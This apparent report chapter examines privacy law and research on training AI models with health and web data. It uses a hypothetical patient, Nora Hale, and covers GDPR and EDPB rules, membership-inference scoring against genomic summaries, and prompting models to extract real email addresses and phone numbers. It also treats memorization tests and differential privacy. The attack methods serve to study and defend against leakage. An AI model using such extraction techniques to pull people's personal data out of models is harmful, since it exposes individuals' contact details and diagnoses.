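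People can't change their genome after a leak, as they could a password or an address. A genome also becomes more revealing over time, because researchers keep discovering what more of its variants mean. A sensitivity label that was right when a donor gave a sample may be wrong 20 years later, when the donor's children are looking for insurance. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers doesn't mention DNA sequences, but HHS says that an identifying characteristic "may be anything that distinguishes an individual and allows for identification", which describes a genome well.

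### The case for sharing

Withholding medical data also harms patients. *What is the patient re-identification risk*, a paper by British researchers, points out that much of the useful information in mental health, pathology and imaging exists only as free text. If hospitals share only tables, research will favour patients whose illnesses are easy to code. A woman with a rare lung disease has more to gain than most from pooled records, because no single hospital sees enough cases to study.

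The documented harm is also small. El Emam and colleagues' review found only one attack on health records that met a recognised standard. Jegorova and colleagues accept that rare combinations of diagnoses can identify patients, but note that researchers rely on statistical checks to make this very unlikely.

The low count is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who recognises a colleague in a dataset has no reason to publish the fact. It does suggest that mass re-identification of patients isn't happening openly. The benefit of careful sharing probably outweighs the risk for a typical patient with common illnesses and no public account of them, but we can infer very little about Nora's risk from the average.

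Data custodians can let researchers use records without giving them copies. In a controlled research environment, approved researchers analyse the data on computers run by the custodian, who removes direct identifiers, prevents downloads and checks results before releasing them. The British researchers conclude that the risk from free text is "very low" under these conditions. They add that most projects need people to read only a sample of notes, to develop and check a program that then processes the rest without anyone reading them.

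Such environments can also allow better masking. One method replaces identifiers with invented ones, so that if the program misses a real name, readers can't tell it from the false names around it. At South London and Maudsley, a British mental-health trust, the masking program looks up each patient's name in the hospital's records before searching the notes, and it finds 98% of identifiers. A developer who downloads masked notes from elsewhere can't check them against the patients' real names.

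British and EU law generally still treats these de-identified notes as personal data because someone can link them back to patients, so the custodian keeps its legal duties. By contrast, an American hospital that has met either HIPAA standard can publish the notes and stop monitoring them.

Controlled access works best when researchers take away a table or graph, which staff can inspect. Nobody can tell whether a language model trained on the notes contains one patient's history by reading its parameters. From 2029, the EU's European Health Data Space will open most kinds of health data to approved researchers, but they will be able to download only non-personal data from its secure environments. Before they can take out a model trained on Nora's note, someone will have to decide whether the model itself is personal data.

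## How the law treats datasets that cannot be sorted

When a developer cannot separate the personal records in a dataset from the others, European law generally treats all of them as personal data. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for every person in it. If some records are still personal and the holder does not treat them separately, the whole dataset comes under the GDPR.

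Suppose a hospital has a table of 10,000 patients, and Nora Hale is the only one anyone could realistically identify. Her row is enough to bring the table under the GDPR. The hospital could move her row to a separate file and share the other 9,999 as anonymous data. This is easy because the hospital knows which row to move, but a developer with a billion web pages usually doesn't know which pages contain personal data.

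The CJEU had already adopted a similar rule for sensitive data in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had ordered Meta to stop combining people's Facebook accounts with data about their visits to other websites and apps unless they consented. Some of those visits, such as to a dating site, could reveal facts on the GDPR's list. The court held that, unless an exception applies, the ban in Article 9 covers a whole dataset if it contains even one sensitive item and the company cannot separate the sensitive data from the rest when collecting it.

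### A web crawl under a literal reading

If one web page in 100 reveals something about a person's health, religion or another listed matter, a crawl of a billion pages contains 10 million such pages. If a filter misses each one with probability m, its chance of removing them all is (1 − m)^10,000,000. To have even a 50% chance, the filter could miss no more than about 7 sensitive pages in 100 million. The best detector in the REDACT test missed 23% of the most sensitive details.

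Read literally, the *Meta* judgment therefore makes an entire general web crawl sensitive data, including its recipes and software manuals. The developer would need an Article 9 exception for the whole crawl, and none fits well. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another consultation draft from July, explains why consent is impractical. A company that scrapes the web (copies pages automatically) has no direct relationship with the people on those pages and probably cannot identify them all. The exception for data that people have manifestly made public does not cover what others publish about them.

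Cleaning the data after collection does not solve the legal problem, because the developer often cannot tell whether a page contains sensitive data until the scraper has copied it, and copying is already processing. Anonymisation is also processing, and according to the EDPB, anonymising a dataset that contains special category data requires an Article 9 exception. If the anonymisation is part of the same activity as the collection, the developer can normally rely on the same exception for both. A developer who collected the data without an exception therefore has no earlier exception to rely on when anonymising it.

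Ordinary personal data are less of an obstacle because a developer can rely on legitimate interests. The EDPB thinks a text generator project may generally pass the balancing test if its developer uses only freely accessible pages whose authors have clearly made the content public, respects copyright, limits memorisation, lists its sources and helps people exercise their rights. A company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, without any safeguards, cannot rely on legitimate interests.

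Personal data mixed in with anonymous data therefore means more work for a developer, and sensitive data could make the whole project illegal.

### The search-engine precedent

The EDPB's proposed solution comes from *GC and Others*, a 2019 CJEU judgment about Google. Four people in France had asked Google to remove links from the search results for their names. The linked pages covered subjects such as a politician's private life, one man's role in the Church of Scientology and another's criminal conviction.

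A search engine also has trouble separating sensitive data from the rest, because it indexes pages automatically. The court refused to exempt search engines from the ban on processing sensitive data, but it held that the ban applies to an operator only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google was responsible because it listed a page in the results for a person's name. It had to check that page when the person asked, but it did not have to check the whole web in advance.

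The EDPB accepts that this reasoning can apply to scraping for AI training, but not as a general exemption. A developer has to show, case by case, that four conditions hold:

1. The processing is similar in relevant ways to what a search engine does.
2. Any processing of special category data is incidental and residual, and none is intentional.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether and how far the data include special categories, and therefore to prevent their collection.
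4. The developer takes measures within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities to prevent the spread of such data.

Before collection, the developer must set precise criteria, apply filters and exclude sites that by their nature contain special category data. After collection, it must delete any such data as soon as it identifies them, including when someone makes a plausible request. During training and use, it must test whether attackers can extract the data from the model, filter the model's outputs and keep monitoring them. The EDPB adds that, as methods improve, the developer should consider "unlearning", which removes the influence of particular data from a trained model.

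The comparison to a search engine is the weakest part of this approach. A search engine can drop a link in response to a complaint, but the EDPB acknowledges that personal data is hard to delete from a trained model. People can also search for their own names on Google, but they have no comparable way to check a private training set. The draft does not specify which similarities are relevant, so a developer cannot know whether a regulator would accept the comparison.

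### When being unable to sort becomes a defence

Under the *Meta* judgment, the ban on processing sensitive data extends to the whole dataset if a company cannot separate that data from the rest. In the EDPB's draft, however, this inability is one of the conditions for relaxing the ban.

This could penalise careful developers. Suppose a developer checks a random sample of 10,000 pages after filtering and finds that 50 still reveal listed facts. It can estimate that a billion-page dataset contains about five million more such pages, without knowing which ones. Read literally, the third condition might then fail, because the developer has assessed how far the data include special categories. A developer who never took a sample could still claim not to know. The EDPB presumably does not intend this, since it also requires developers to check regularly that their measures work. The final version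 could avoid the problem by making the condition depend on whether a developer can find the individual items, rather than whether it can estimate their number.

The draft also sets no numerical limit on "residual" data. It defines incidental and residual collection as unintended processing that happens to some extent despite preventive measures. Because the definition requires preventive measures, even a few hundred pages might not count as residual if the developer took none, though five million could if it had tried hard enough to avoid them.

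Developers can make their own data harder to assess. The EDPB warns that a developer whose crawler follows every link it finds may know little about what has been collected. The draft does not specify whether this difficulty counts towards the third condition. But a developer that crawled without criteria would not have taken the measures required before collection, and would struggle to show that it needed so much personal data.

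The defence may also disappear as detectors improve. The EDPB expects developers to follow the state of the art, so a filter that was good enough for one crawl may not be for the next.

Nora's hospital could not use this defence to train a language model on clinical notes, because it would be processing health data on purpose and could easily recognise them. The defence would also be weak for data from a forum for lung patients, because a developer can tell from the forum's subject that it contains health data and should exclude it.

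The defence fits stray remarks better. Suppose Nora comments on a village news site that her lung disease will keep her from ringing the bells on Sunday, and a neighbour replies that Nora's sister has it too. A general web crawler could collect both remarks even though nobody was looking for health data. Nora may have made her own illness public, but her sister has not.

### The Cologne ruling

The EDPB's scraping guidelines cover private organisations that take data from outside sources. They do not cover a company that trains a model on its own users' posts, as Meta planned to do with public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent injunction against the training. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to start.

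The judges accepted that the posts would include sensitive data, some of it about people other than the poster. The court relied on the exception for data manifestly made public to cover facts that users had put on their own public profiles. For facts about other people, it followed the reasoning in *GC and Others* and held that the ban would apply only once the person concerned asked Meta to remove the data. The court also took into account that search engines could already find these posts, and that users could object or make their posts private.

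If the remark about Nora's sister had been on Facebook, the sister would have had to ask Meta to remove it, even though she might not use Facebook or know that the remark existed. Under the EDPB's draft, a developer who scraped the same remark from a news site would have to try to filter it out before anyone complained. The Cologne approach is easier for developers to follow, but it relies mostly on removal requests from the people least likely to know that the data exists.

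The ruling has limited authority because the court examined the case only provisionally, as is usual in urgent proceedings, and its decision does not bind courts in other disputes. The EDPB's guidelines do not bind courts either, even once they are final.

### The proposed exemption

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a change that could make the law clearer. Its Digital Omnibus bill would add an exception, Article 9(2)(k), to the ban on using special category data, for developing and operating AI. According to a Council of the EU paper, the exception would apply when an organisation does not aim to process such data but some remain in its datasets, provided it takes suitable safeguards.

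The Commission's text would require developers to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and to remove any they found. If removal required disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Developers would no longer have to argue that training a model resembles running a search engine.

Some governments doubted the idea. In March 2026, Latvia objected, in comments circulated by the Council of the EU, that an exception for a single technology would undermine the GDPR's neutrality between technologies. The objection is reasonable, because a company that builds a searchable archive of old forum posts has the same sorting problem as an AI developer but could not rely on Article 9(2)(k).

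In April the Presidency of the Council of the EU, the government chairing the talks, suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual" processing. According to its note, this would cover organisations that do not initially intend to process sensitive data but end up doing so as a result of their main activity.

The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the text keeps the exception in its narrower form. Training data may contain special category data only incidentally and as a residue, and developers may not collect such data on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete them. If that is technically impossible, it must prevent them from appearing in outputs or reaching third parties. Technical impossibility is a stricter standard than disproportionate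 effort, because deleting data from a trained model may be possible but very expensive, for example by retraining the model without them.

The exception is not yet law. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament was expected to settle its own position in February 2027. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. Cornelißen reports that Germany's chief complaint was weak protection for trade secrets, so its vote was not mainly a protest about AI training.

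### The dispute over the exemption

Supporters of the exemption mainly argue that a literal reading of the current law bans training general-purpose models on web data, however careful the developer is. No filter can guarantee that a billion pages contain no sensitive fact, and the CJEU's broad view of indirect inferences makes filtering harder still. If every developer is breaking the law, regulators have to choose whom to punish, and a developer gains little legal protection by filtering well.

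Barczentewicz recommended adopting the exemption together with another proposed article, which would name legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI. In a mixed dataset, that article would cover the ordinary personal data, and the exemption would cover any sensitive data that remained.

The campaign group noyb has focused its criticism on the article about legitimate interests. In *AI* (2026), noyb argues that the Council's text would let companies use almost any personal data they can obtain, including chats and social-media posts from decades ago, by automatically assuming that the companies' interests prevail. The group's leader, Max Schrems, had warned of a data "land grab" a month earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

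Cornelißen reads the text differently. The article refers to the GDPR's provision on legitimate interests, so companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The Council also guarantees safeguards and a right to object. noyb replies that these protections would apply anyway. That is largely true when a company relies on legitimate interests, but Cornelißen reports that the Council would extend the right to object to AI processing on any legal basis. At present, people who have consented can withdraw consent but cannot use the general right to object.

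The exemption for sensitive data is open to a similar criticism, because it could reward indiscriminate collection. A developer that takes everything on the web can easily show that some sensitive data got in by accident, while one that selects 500 medical websites cannot, even if it collects far fewer facts about far fewer people. A duty to delete any sensitive data the developer finds also does little if the developer has a reason not to look.

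Both sides have a point, and how broad the exemption is depends on what developers must do before they can rely on it. If they only have to avoid collecting sensitive data on purpose, the critics are right that almost any large crawl would qualify. The EDPB's draft is stricter. It requires developers to use narrow collection criteria, filters and regular checks, and to prove that these work. Those duties might not keep the remark about Nora's sister out of a training set, but they would give the developer a legal reason to look for it, even if she never found out that her neighbour had written it.

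## Which leaks each label tells a developer to guard against

After labeling a dataset, a developer still has to decide which leaks to test the trained model for. Privacy laws seldom name particular leaks, but each label suggests an obvious one. The table below shows these leaks for Nora Hale's data.

| What the label covers | Leak it points to | What goes unguarded for Nora if the label is wrong |
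|---|---|---|
| Direct identifiers, such as names and phone numbers | Verbatim output | A detector misses her phone number, and the language model trained on her note can reproduce it |
| Sensitive attributes, such as a diagnosis | Attribute inference | The hospital treats her row as ordinary personal data and never checks whether a neighbour can use the disease predictor to work out her diagnosis |
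| A dataset whose topic is sensitive | Membership inference | The hospital trains a model on its lung clinic's patients, sees no diagnosis column, and never checks whether outsiders can tell that she was one of them |
| Non-personal data | Property inference | The hospital worries only about totals, such as its share of lung patients, although someone can identify her and every other leak in this table can affect her |

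Wrongly labelling data as non-personal is again the most serious mistake, because the developer then has no reason to run any test that concerns individuals.

Data correctly labelled non-personal can still expose people to harm. A post on BMJ's blog site points out that anonymisation does not prevent inferences that stigmatise a group, such as people who live near an industrial site. If a model revealed that a postcode had an unusually high rate of lung disease, insurers could treat all its residents worse without identifying any of them.

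The table is only a starting point, because people label columns or phrases, while several leaks concern whole records. A hospital that marks only the diagnosis column as sensitive has not considered whether someone could recognise Nora from her row as a whole. Similarly, if the hospital masks the phone number in her note, the model may still reproduce the rest of the note.

A model can still learn sensitive information after the column containing it is deleted, just as it can learn race from X-rays. Jegorova and colleagues cite evidence that censoring attributes unrelated to a model's task does not stop the model from learning them.

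### Membership in a disease study

Published averages seem to be among the least personal kinds of medical data. Genetic studies of disease compare people with and without an illness at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly varies. Until August 2008, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) posted the results openly, including how common each variant was in each group, according to NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008).

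That month, Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* how to detect one person's DNA in a mixture from many people, even when that person had contributed less than 0.1% of it. They intended the method for forensic samples, but it also works on a study's published averages, because these describe the participants in much the same way as a laboratory measurement describes a mixture.

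It compares three numbers at each position: the person's own value (0, 0.5 or 1, for no copies, one copy or two copies of the variant), the variant's frequency in the general population, and its frequency in the study group. The score for the position is

|person − population| − |person − study group|.

Suppose Nora has two copies of a variant whose frequency is 0.40 in the population and 0.41 in the study group. The score is |1 − 0.40| − |1 − 0.41| = 0.01. It is positive because the study group's frequency is slightly closer to Nora's value of 1 than the population's is.

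One such score is almost useless on its own, because chance moves the average far more than any single participant does. But if Nora took part, her scores tend to be slightly higher across the positions, and adding them up makes the difference easier to detect. In a simplified version of the test, with K independent positions and N participants, a participant's total is about √(K/N) standard deviations higher than an outsider's. With 50,000 positions and 1,000 participants, the difference is about seven standard deviations, so mistaking one for the other would be very rare.

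The attacker needs Nora's DNA profile and a reference population with similar ancestry to the study group. In 2008, few people had anyone else's DNA profile. The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access* reported that David Craig, one of the researchers, said NIH had taken the finding very seriously although "it really sounds kind of farfetched".

NIH took the files off its public pages on 25 August 2008, according to NIH (2008). Researchers could still use them but had to apply and agree to protect confidentiality. The Wellcome Trust in Britain and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts also withdrew aggregate data. The protection was incomplete because journals kept publishing similar figures to support their articles' conclusions, as NIH's *Access to Genomic Summary Results* acknowledges.

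In 2018 NIH reopened most of the summaries but let institutions keep access controlled for sensitive studies, such as those of small isolated populations or stigmatised conditions. This policy is close to the rule in the table. Membership of a group of healthy volunteers reveals little about Nora, unlike membership of a group of patients. The two groups' averages can look identical, so a developer has to know how the study chose its participants.

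### Counting the real addresses in a model's output

Language models write many convincing email addresses that belong to nobody, so a researcher who counts every address in a model's output as a leak will overestimate how much the model leaks.

In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) avoided this by checking outputs against a known training set. They used models trained on The Pile, a public text collection that includes emails from the collapsed American energy company Enron. They compiled 86,689 real addresses and 27,262 real phone numbers from these emails.

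They then prompted GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model released in 2021, 5,000 times with only blank email headers. On average over three runs, it produced 4,963 different strings that looked like email addresses, of which 374 (7.5%) were on the list. Prompts taken from the openings of real training emails produced 413 listed addresses, so knowing some of the training data helped very little. It helped more with phone numbers, raising the average from 76 to 180.

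Checking a model's output against its training data can greatly change the result. An earlier study had reported 245 email addresses from GPT-Neo, a smaller model. When Makhlouf and colleagues repeated the experiment, the model produced an average of 1,632 address-like strings, but only 27 were real addresses from the Enron emails. The number of real addresses may be higher, because they did not check the rest of The Pile.

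Larger models leaked more. In a family of models that differed only in size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters produced 263 real addresses per run, while a model about a ninth that size produced six.

Repetition mattered even more. Across all the models and prompts, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered only three of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, but 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. In Nora's hospital, a clinician whose phone number appears at the bottom of thousands of letters would be at much greater risk than Nora, whose number appears in one note. If a detector labels both as "phone number", the label doesn't show this difference in risk.

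### Hints in the prompt

A model can also produce a real email address that it hasn't memorized. If asked for Nora Hale's address, it might combine her first and last names with the domain of a popular email provider and happen to be correct.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tried to separate such guesses from memory. For each personal detail, they measured how much of it the prompt already contained:

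overlap = length of the longest stretch shared with the prompt ÷ length of the detail.

If the prompt gives a fax number as 0555 0143 and the target is Nora's phone number, 0555 0142, the first seven of eight digits match, so the overlap is about 0.88. A model needs to guess only the last digit to complete the phone number.

Luo and colleagues tested models trained on a public web collection in 32 languages. Given the text that preceded each address in its training data, the largest model completed about 1.1% of the addresses correctly. The average overlap between prompt and address was 0.90 for correct completions and 0.50 for incorrect ones. For prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the model completed almost no addresses correctly. It also completed addresses that were not in its training data at nearly the same rate when the overlap was similar, which is strong evidence that most of its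 successes were guesses.

They also asked the same model 20,000 times in each language to list email addresses, without naming anyone in the request. It produced only 140 real ones, and the output often included generic addresses beginning with words like "info" or "service". Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier tests greatly overstated the privacy risk.

Their explanation does not account for the 374 Enron addresses, because a blank header contains no name to guess from. GPT-J may have learned that Enron employees' addresses combined first and last names, and then generated some that happened to be real. Makhlouf and colleagues accept this possibility but still count such an address as leaked, because it exposes a real person's contact details. However, the models produced over a quarter of the most repeated addresses and almost none of those that occurred once, which guessing alone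 would not easily explain. This suggests that memorization also played a large part.

Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J on the Enron emails, prompting it with the text before each address. It completed 333 addresses. The average overlap was 0.77 for these and 0.55 for the failures. This gap is in the same direction as in their main test but about half as large, so hints may explain less of GPT-J's output than of the multilingual model's.

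The cause of a leak affects what a developer can do about it. Removing Nora's address from the training data should help if a model has memorised it, but will make no difference if the model infers it from her name, as anyone could without a model.

These experiments are limited evidence about current models. The newest systems are far larger than GPT-J, which would increase memorisation if the trend with size continued. But many developers now remove duplicate text before training, and chatbots are trained further in ways that make them less likely to continue a blank email header. Outsiders cannot repeat Makhlouf's check on most leading commercial models because the training data are secret. Luo and colleagues did not test models that had been further trained on private data, which is how a hospital would probably use its notes.

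### Removing only the flagged records

A developer can use labels to find the records most at risk, remove them and train on the rest. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* using CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles. They trained 200,000 models on random halves of it and measured how often a membership test worked for each picture. Then they removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, trained new models and tested the remaining 45,000.

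When set to wrongly flag only one in 10,000 pictures that were not in the training data, the test originally recognised 1.5% of those that were. It recognised only 0.1% of the 45,000 safer pictures, so removing the others should have cut its success rate 15-fold. After the model was retrained without them, however, the test recognised 0.6% of the remaining pictures, including some that had previously been safe.

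A model tends to memorise unusual examples, and what counts as unusual depends on the rest of the data, so removing some examples can expose others. Carlini and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen pictures raised the membership test's accuracy on another picture from 66% to 81%. Removing 5,000 pictures at random had almost no effect, so the increase was not due to the dataset being smaller.

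Suppose Nora's sister is also a patient at the hospital, and the two women are the only patients in the table with their disease. If the hospital removes Nora's row because an audit flagged it, her sister's row becomes the only one with that disease. The model may then rely on that row more heavily, and a membership test that used to fail on the sister may succeed.

Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found a similar effect in language models. They trained GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters, further on text containing Enron email addresses, each of which appeared once. They then deleted the addresses that the model reproduced from the data and trained again from the same starting point. The new model reproduced different addresses in response to the same 25,000 prompts. Those prompts produced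 no more addresses after four rounds of deletion.

Training involves some randomness, so Borkar and colleagues also retrained the model five times without deleting anything. The models retrained with deletions consistently revealed more new addresses than those retrained without them. The newly exposed addresses had already been more predictable to the original model than the ones that never leaked, which suggests they had been close to leaking from the start.

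Adding some people's details to the training data can expose other people's. When Borkar and colleagues increased the number of addresses in the training data tenfold, they could extract up to about 7.5 times as many of the original addresses. They also found 177 addresses that did not leak when the model was first trained on them but leaked after later training on similar text, such as other addresses with the same first name. When they removed the overlapping text from the later training data, all but ten stopped leaking.

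These results undermine the idea of protecting only flagged records, because a record's risk depends on which other records are in the training set, and a fixed label can't capture that. An audit that finds Nora's sister safe applies to one model and one dataset, and may be wrong as soon as another patient withdraws. Detectors also miss many details, and deleting the ones they find may increase the exposure of the ones they miss.

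Deletion still protects the people whose records the developer removes. But in Carlini's experiment it made the remaining pictures easier to recognise, raising the attack's success rate on them from 0.1% to 0.6%. The records that remain after a deletion may therefore be less safe than they looked before. The size of the effect in medical data is uncertain, because Carlini and colleagues used pictures and Borkar and colleagues mainly used email addresses.

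### Leakage and learning

The EDPB's test for datasets is whether a conclusion depends on a person's own record. The same test separates leakage from learning in a trained model. A model that learns that smoking causes lung cancer reveals a raised risk even for a smoker who was never in its training data, so revealing that risk is not leakage.

A study of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, started a dispute over this distinction. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes, so researchers have built models that use genetic data to recommend a dose. *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) showed that an attacker with such a model and some facts about a patient, including the patient's dose, could infer the patient's genetic markers more accurately than chance. The paper presented this as a privacy risk of releasing the model.

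Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in a 2016 blog post that most of this was ordinary statistical inference. Genes affect the dose, so anyone who knows a patient's dose can infer something about that patient's genes, even if the patient was never in the study. Keeping one patient's record out of the training data would hardly have protected that patient. Preventing the inference entirely would have required stopping researchers from learning how the drug works.

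McSherry's argument suggests a way to measure leakage. For a given person, it is the difference between two probabilities:

chance of a correct guess with their record in training − chance of a correct guess without it.

Suppose an attacker who knows Nora's age and symptoms has a 60% chance of guessing her diagnosis correctly by using the disease predictor. If a predictor trained without her row would give the attacker a 59% chance, only one percentage point is leakage. If it would give a 20% chance, 40 points are leakage, and the hospital has exposed her by using her row.

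The distinction is less clear for rare conditions. If Nora is the only patient in the data with a particular combination of symptoms and disease, whatever the model learns about that combination comes from her record. The hospital might call it medical knowledge, but nobody could learn it from this dataset without learning about Nora.

Learning can also cause harm. An insurer might use the link between smoking and cancer to charge a smoker more, and deleting training records would not help him. He would need a rule on how insurers may use such predictions. Fredrikson and colleagues identified a real concern for patients, even if most of it is not leakage.

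### Grading leaks by harm

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar distinction to models trained on coded hospital records. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with a cough and weight loss, but not for a 36-year-old with only high blood pressure and knee pain just because a patient like that in the training data had it.

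They designed six tests and ran them on EHRMamba2, a model that predicts the next entries in a patient's record. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a large research database of American hospital records, so they could compare the model's output with real patients' histories.

One test measured how closely the model's predictions matched a patient's record. The match improved when the model was given more of the record. But the closest matches were short runs of routine laboratory tests, usually with normal results. Reproducing these would do a patient much less harm than revealing a single HIV diagnosis, so a similarity score is a poor measure of how harmful a leak would be.

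Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore ran another test only for diagnoses that carry stigma: infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental health conditions. They removed any codes directly related to the condition from the prompt, generated many continuations, and flagged a patient if more than 30% of them contained the diagnosis. They flagged no one when the prompt contained only a patient's age. When it contained the first 50 codes of each record, they flagged 202 patients for mental health conditions. About 72% of those flags were correct, but they covered only 11% of the patients who had such a condition.

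Tonekaboni and colleagues then examined individual flags. In one case, the model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, a diagnosis a doctor might also have suspected. In another, it predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little more than a history of falls. They considered this second case suspicious because the prompt contained no clear sign of the diagnosis.

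To check suspicious cases, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If the model had memorised one person, a small change in age should make the prediction disappear. In the two examples they describe in detail, predictions of hepatitis C and alcohol abuse stayed similar for people of similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. In their membership test, they found no significant difference between patients in the training data and patients outside it.

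These results are reassuring about EHRMamba2, but changing the age is a weak check. Age was the only demographic fact the model used, and the model might have recognised a patient by an unusual sequence of treatments instead. Retraining the model without the patient would measure leakage more directly, but doing so for thousands of people would take far more computation.

The approach also depends on someone deciding which facts are harmful. Nora's lung disease falls outside the three stigmatised groups, so this version of the test would not cover it, although she could lose a job if it leaked. Tonekaboni and colleagues say that other developers can choose different categories. A hospital could add rare diseases, because a rare diagnosis may also reveal who the patient is.

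### When the model itself is personal data

If a model can reveal its training data, the law may treat the model as personal data too. In 2021 Jegorova and colleagues wrote that models were not covered by the GDPR, but that membership inference supported the argument for classifying them according to the sensitive data they were trained on. European regulators have since disagreed about this.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data. Training breaks text into fragments and turns the relationships between them into numbers, which in the authority's view do not relate to any particular person. It concluded that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, but that the GDPR still applies to the training, and to prompts and outputs that concern people. On this view, Nora could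 object if a chatbot printed her diagnosis, but she could not demand that the company delete it from the model's parameters.

The EDPB took a different position in *Opinion 28/2024*, issued that December. It held that authorities cannot assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous and must judge each case separately. A model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, taking into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use:

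- someone extracts personal data about people in the training set from the model itself
- a user obtains such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident

A model designed to reveal information about people in its training data, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, cannot be anonymous. For other models, the developer has to provide evidence of anonymity, including results from tests for leaks such as membership inference and verbatim output. Stalla-Bourdillon notes that the opinion extends the idea of anonymisation from datasets to models, and stresses who has to prove that the data are anonymous.

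How much effort it takes to get personal data out of a model matters more than whether the data is readable in its parameters. The Hamburg authority is right that nobody can find Nora's name by reading a list of parameters, but an encrypted file doesn't contain readable names either, and it is still personal data for anyone with the key. GPT-J produced hundreds of real addresses from blank headers, which required no special skill, so it would be hard to call it anonymous under the EDPB's test. Luo's results support calling the multilingual models anonymous with respect to many individual addresses, although the EDPB would require the developer to consider everyone in the training data.

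In 2024, an amendment added California's rule on AI systems "capable of outputting" personal information. Unlike the EDPB's test, the rule sets no threshold for how likely that output must be. A model that printed Nora's phone number once in a million attempts might therefore contain her personal information in California but be anonymous in Europe.

If a language model trained on notes from Nora's hospital is anonymous, the hospital can give it to another institution without applying the GDPR to the transfer. If it isn't, sending the parameters means sending patients' health data, and the recipient takes on legal duties towards people it may be unable to name. The EDPB takes access into account, so a model that only hospital staff can use may need less testing than one anyone can download.

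A finding that the model is anonymous would also apply only to the version the hospital tested. If a patient withdrew and the hospital retrained the model without that patient's notes, other patients' details could become easier to extract. The hospital would have to test the new model before sharing it.

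## Protection that does not depend on sorting the data

A hospital that has to retest its model whenever a patient withdraws might prefer a defence that works for any mix of patients, even when a program misses a revealing phrase. The simplest such defence is to stop sorting and give every record the strongest label.

### Treating every record as sensitive

Many researchers already do this with the data they receive, as Jegorova and colleagues observed. This approach does not rely on a detector, so it covers details that one might miss, such as Nora Hale's bell-ringing. The label also stays correct if someone later finds a way to identify the patients. And the developer does not remove flagged records and train on the rest, which could make some of the remaining people easier to recognise.

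Treating all data as sensitive adds little burden for a hospital, since nearly everything in its patient files is health data anyway. The burden is much greater for a web crawl, where even recipes would need an exception to the GDPR's ban on using sensitive data.

Asking everyone for consent isn't a good alternative to sorting the data, even where it is possible. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) describes the dispute over whether patients should have to opt in to the European Health Data Space. Supporters of an opt-out warned that requiring opt-in consent would make the data less representative and so distort research. The final law lets patients opt out.

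A label that applies to everything also doesn't help a security team decide what to check first. A team with a week to look for leaks needs to know that Nora's note matters more than the canteen menu. The label doesn't protect anyone by itself, so the developer still has to choose a safeguard, such as a controlled research environment or a training method that limits what a model can reveal.

### Differential privacy

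In 2006 Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy, which limits how much one unit of data can change what a computation reveals. A training procedure meets their definition if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one unit, for example with and without Nora's record.
- M is the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and M(D) is the model it produces from D.
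- S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would print Nora's phone number.
- P is the probability that the trained model falls in that set.
- ε (epsilon) sets the limit. The first probability can be at most e^ε times the second, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection.
- δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails.

The inequality must hold for every such pair of datasets, in either order, and for every S.

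Suppose an acquaintance thinks there is a 50% chance that Nora's record was in the training data, which is odds of 1 to 1. With ε = 2, and ignoring δ, anything the acquaintance sees is at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely with her record as without it. The odds can therefore rise to at most 7.4 to 1, a probability of about 88%. If the acquaintance had started at 1%, the probability could rise to only about 7%.

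These are upper limits, and the actual leakage is often much smaller, but a large ε guarantees very little. With ε = 8, a 50% suspicion could in principle rise to 99.97%.

Differential privacy also limits attribute inference. Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, give an upper bound on how much Nora's record can add to an attacker's chance of guessing her diagnosis:

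(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) ÷ (e^ε + 1).

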